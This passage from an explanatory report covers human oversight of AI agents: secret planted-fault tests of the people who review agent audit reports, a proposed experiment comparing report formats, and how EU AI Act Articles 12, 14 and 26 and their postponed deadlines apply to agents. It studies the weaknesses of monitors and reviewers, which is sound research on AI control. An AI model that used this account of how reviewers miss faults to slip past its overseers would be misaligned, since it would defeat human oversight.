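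After receiving mid-session results in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant who had failed a task despite feeling confident said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions," and then checked more thoroughly. Feedback may therefore improve checking even if, as in that experiment, it doesn't make people's confidence more accurate.

Secret tests can damage trust between reviewers and their employer, since they are another form of workplace surveillance. A firm can reduce the harm by telling reviewers that it plants faults, without saying when, and by keeping the scores out of decisions about pay. The results often depend as much on the report as on the reviewers. If every reviewer misses the same fault, the firm should first look at how the report presented it.

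### An experiment that would compare audit reports

The same method could show which kind of report helps reviewers most. Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) propose such a study in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* but have not run it. Their agents check whether people with disabilities can use a website, for instance with only a keyboard. On 250 test cases taken from expert audits, the agents found 67 of the 78 problems the experts had reported, plus 53 that the experts had not. A reviewer who accepted every finding would catch 67 of the known problems but might also ask developers to fix dozens that don't exist.

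The form of an audit report could affect whether reviewers catch false findings. For example, an agent may notice that the keyboard focus stays on a button and conclude that users can't move away from it, even though some buttons normally keep the focus when selected. An explanation in the technical language of accessibility rules could easily persuade a reviewer that the finding is correct. A link to the recorded key presses would let the reviewer check whether the agent had tried to leave the button.

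Mishra and colleagues suggest comparing reports that give only a verdict, reports that add an explanation, and reports that link to the recorded evidence. They would measure whether people reject incorrect findings, whether they can reproduce real problems, and how much effort the review takes. They would also account for reviewers' expertise, because detailed evidence may help specialists but burden other reviewers.

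An experiment on audit reports for agent runs would need four kinds of case:

| Run | Report | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | identifies the fault | accept the finding and reject the run |
| Faulty | misses the fault | reject the run anyway |
| Sound | contains no findings | accept the run |
| Sound | alleges a fault | reject the finding and accept the run |

Someone who agrees with every report would get half of these right, but would get every one right in an experiment that included only correct reports.

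Every run should appear in all three versions, but each reviewer should see each run only once. If the versions covered different runs, some might get easier ones, which was a weakness of the study that compared a flowchart with two other summaries.

The experiment would also have to be larger than existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70%, researchers would need about 143 judgements of faulty runs for each version, if the judgements are independent. Thirty-six reviewers could provide these if each judged four faulty runs in each version. With an equal number of sound runs added, each reviewer would judge 24 runs across the three versions, which would take about eight hours at 20 minutes a run.

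The answer key also needs checking, because it may miss real problems. Mishra and colleagues think that 27 of the 53 unconfirmed findings may be real problems that the experts didn't list. If all 27 were real, the share of correct findings would rise from 56% to 78%. Planting faults avoids part of this problem because the researchers know where those faults are, but somebody still has to check the supposedly sound runs for faults.

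Finally, the researchers should report time alongside accuracy. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of faults in ten minutes with one version and 70% in fifteen minutes with another. If all the runs are faulty, they catch 3.6 faults an hour with the first version and 2.8 with the second. A firm that can't read all its reports might reasonably prefer the first version. The second is the better choice for a firm that reviews a few dangerous runs.

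### Which agents fall under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it in their work. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that, according to the Commission, the Act fully covers AI agents even though it doesn't define the term. But its human oversight and record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems.

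A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because it is used in an area such as employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. An agent that only writes a firm's internal software usually won't be high-risk, but the same agent probably would be if the firm had it rank job applicants.

This causes difficulty for general-purpose agents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A firm that repurposes an ordinary agent for a high-risk use can also take on the provider's duties. The guidelines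 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### What the Act requires

Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, in logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). It specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, including the names of the people who verified the result. It does not mention saved states. A log could therefore comply with Article 12 and still lack the information needed to restart a run.

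The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act describes, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

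None of the three articles sets a minimum catch rate or requires planted-error tests. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough to document oversight. Green criticised this kind of empty compliance. Test results would be much better evidence that the people on the chart are competent.

### Whether an audit report would satisfy Article 14

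Article 14 lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A report they read after the run helps with some of them:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the audit report contributes |
|---|---|
| understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | a good deal, if the monitor finds the anomalies |
| remain aware of automation bias | little, and a persuasive report may make the bias worse |
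| interpret the output correctly | evidence and context |
| disregard, override or reverse the output | information about what to reverse, but no power to do it |
| intervene or stop the system safely | nothing once the run has ended |

An audit report alone would therefore probably not be enough. The provider would at least have to add a way to stop the agent, and the deployer would have to give somebody the authority to use it.

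A firm might argue that "in use" refers to the months in which it uses the system, not to each run, so reviewing reports between runs counts as oversight. This argument is more convincing if nothing takes effect until a person accepts it, as when an agent ranks job applicants overnight and a recruiter reads the report before any applicant receives an answer. It is much weaker if the agent sends the rejections itself.

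Agents also raise problems that a report can't solve. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act faces significant obstacles because legislators wrote it before agents were widely used. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions. This would also help reviewers, since the inventory would have to include actions like editing a user directory.

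### Later deadlines and missing guidance

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already on the market have a grace period, but they can lose it if their design changes significantly.

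The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay is intended to give policymakers more time to prepare standards, tools and guidelines. Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones that providers can follow. Without them, firms must decide for themselves what effective oversight of a long agent run involves.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidelines on how to meet the requirements were still to come. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026. The Commission had originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but the amended Act has fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late.
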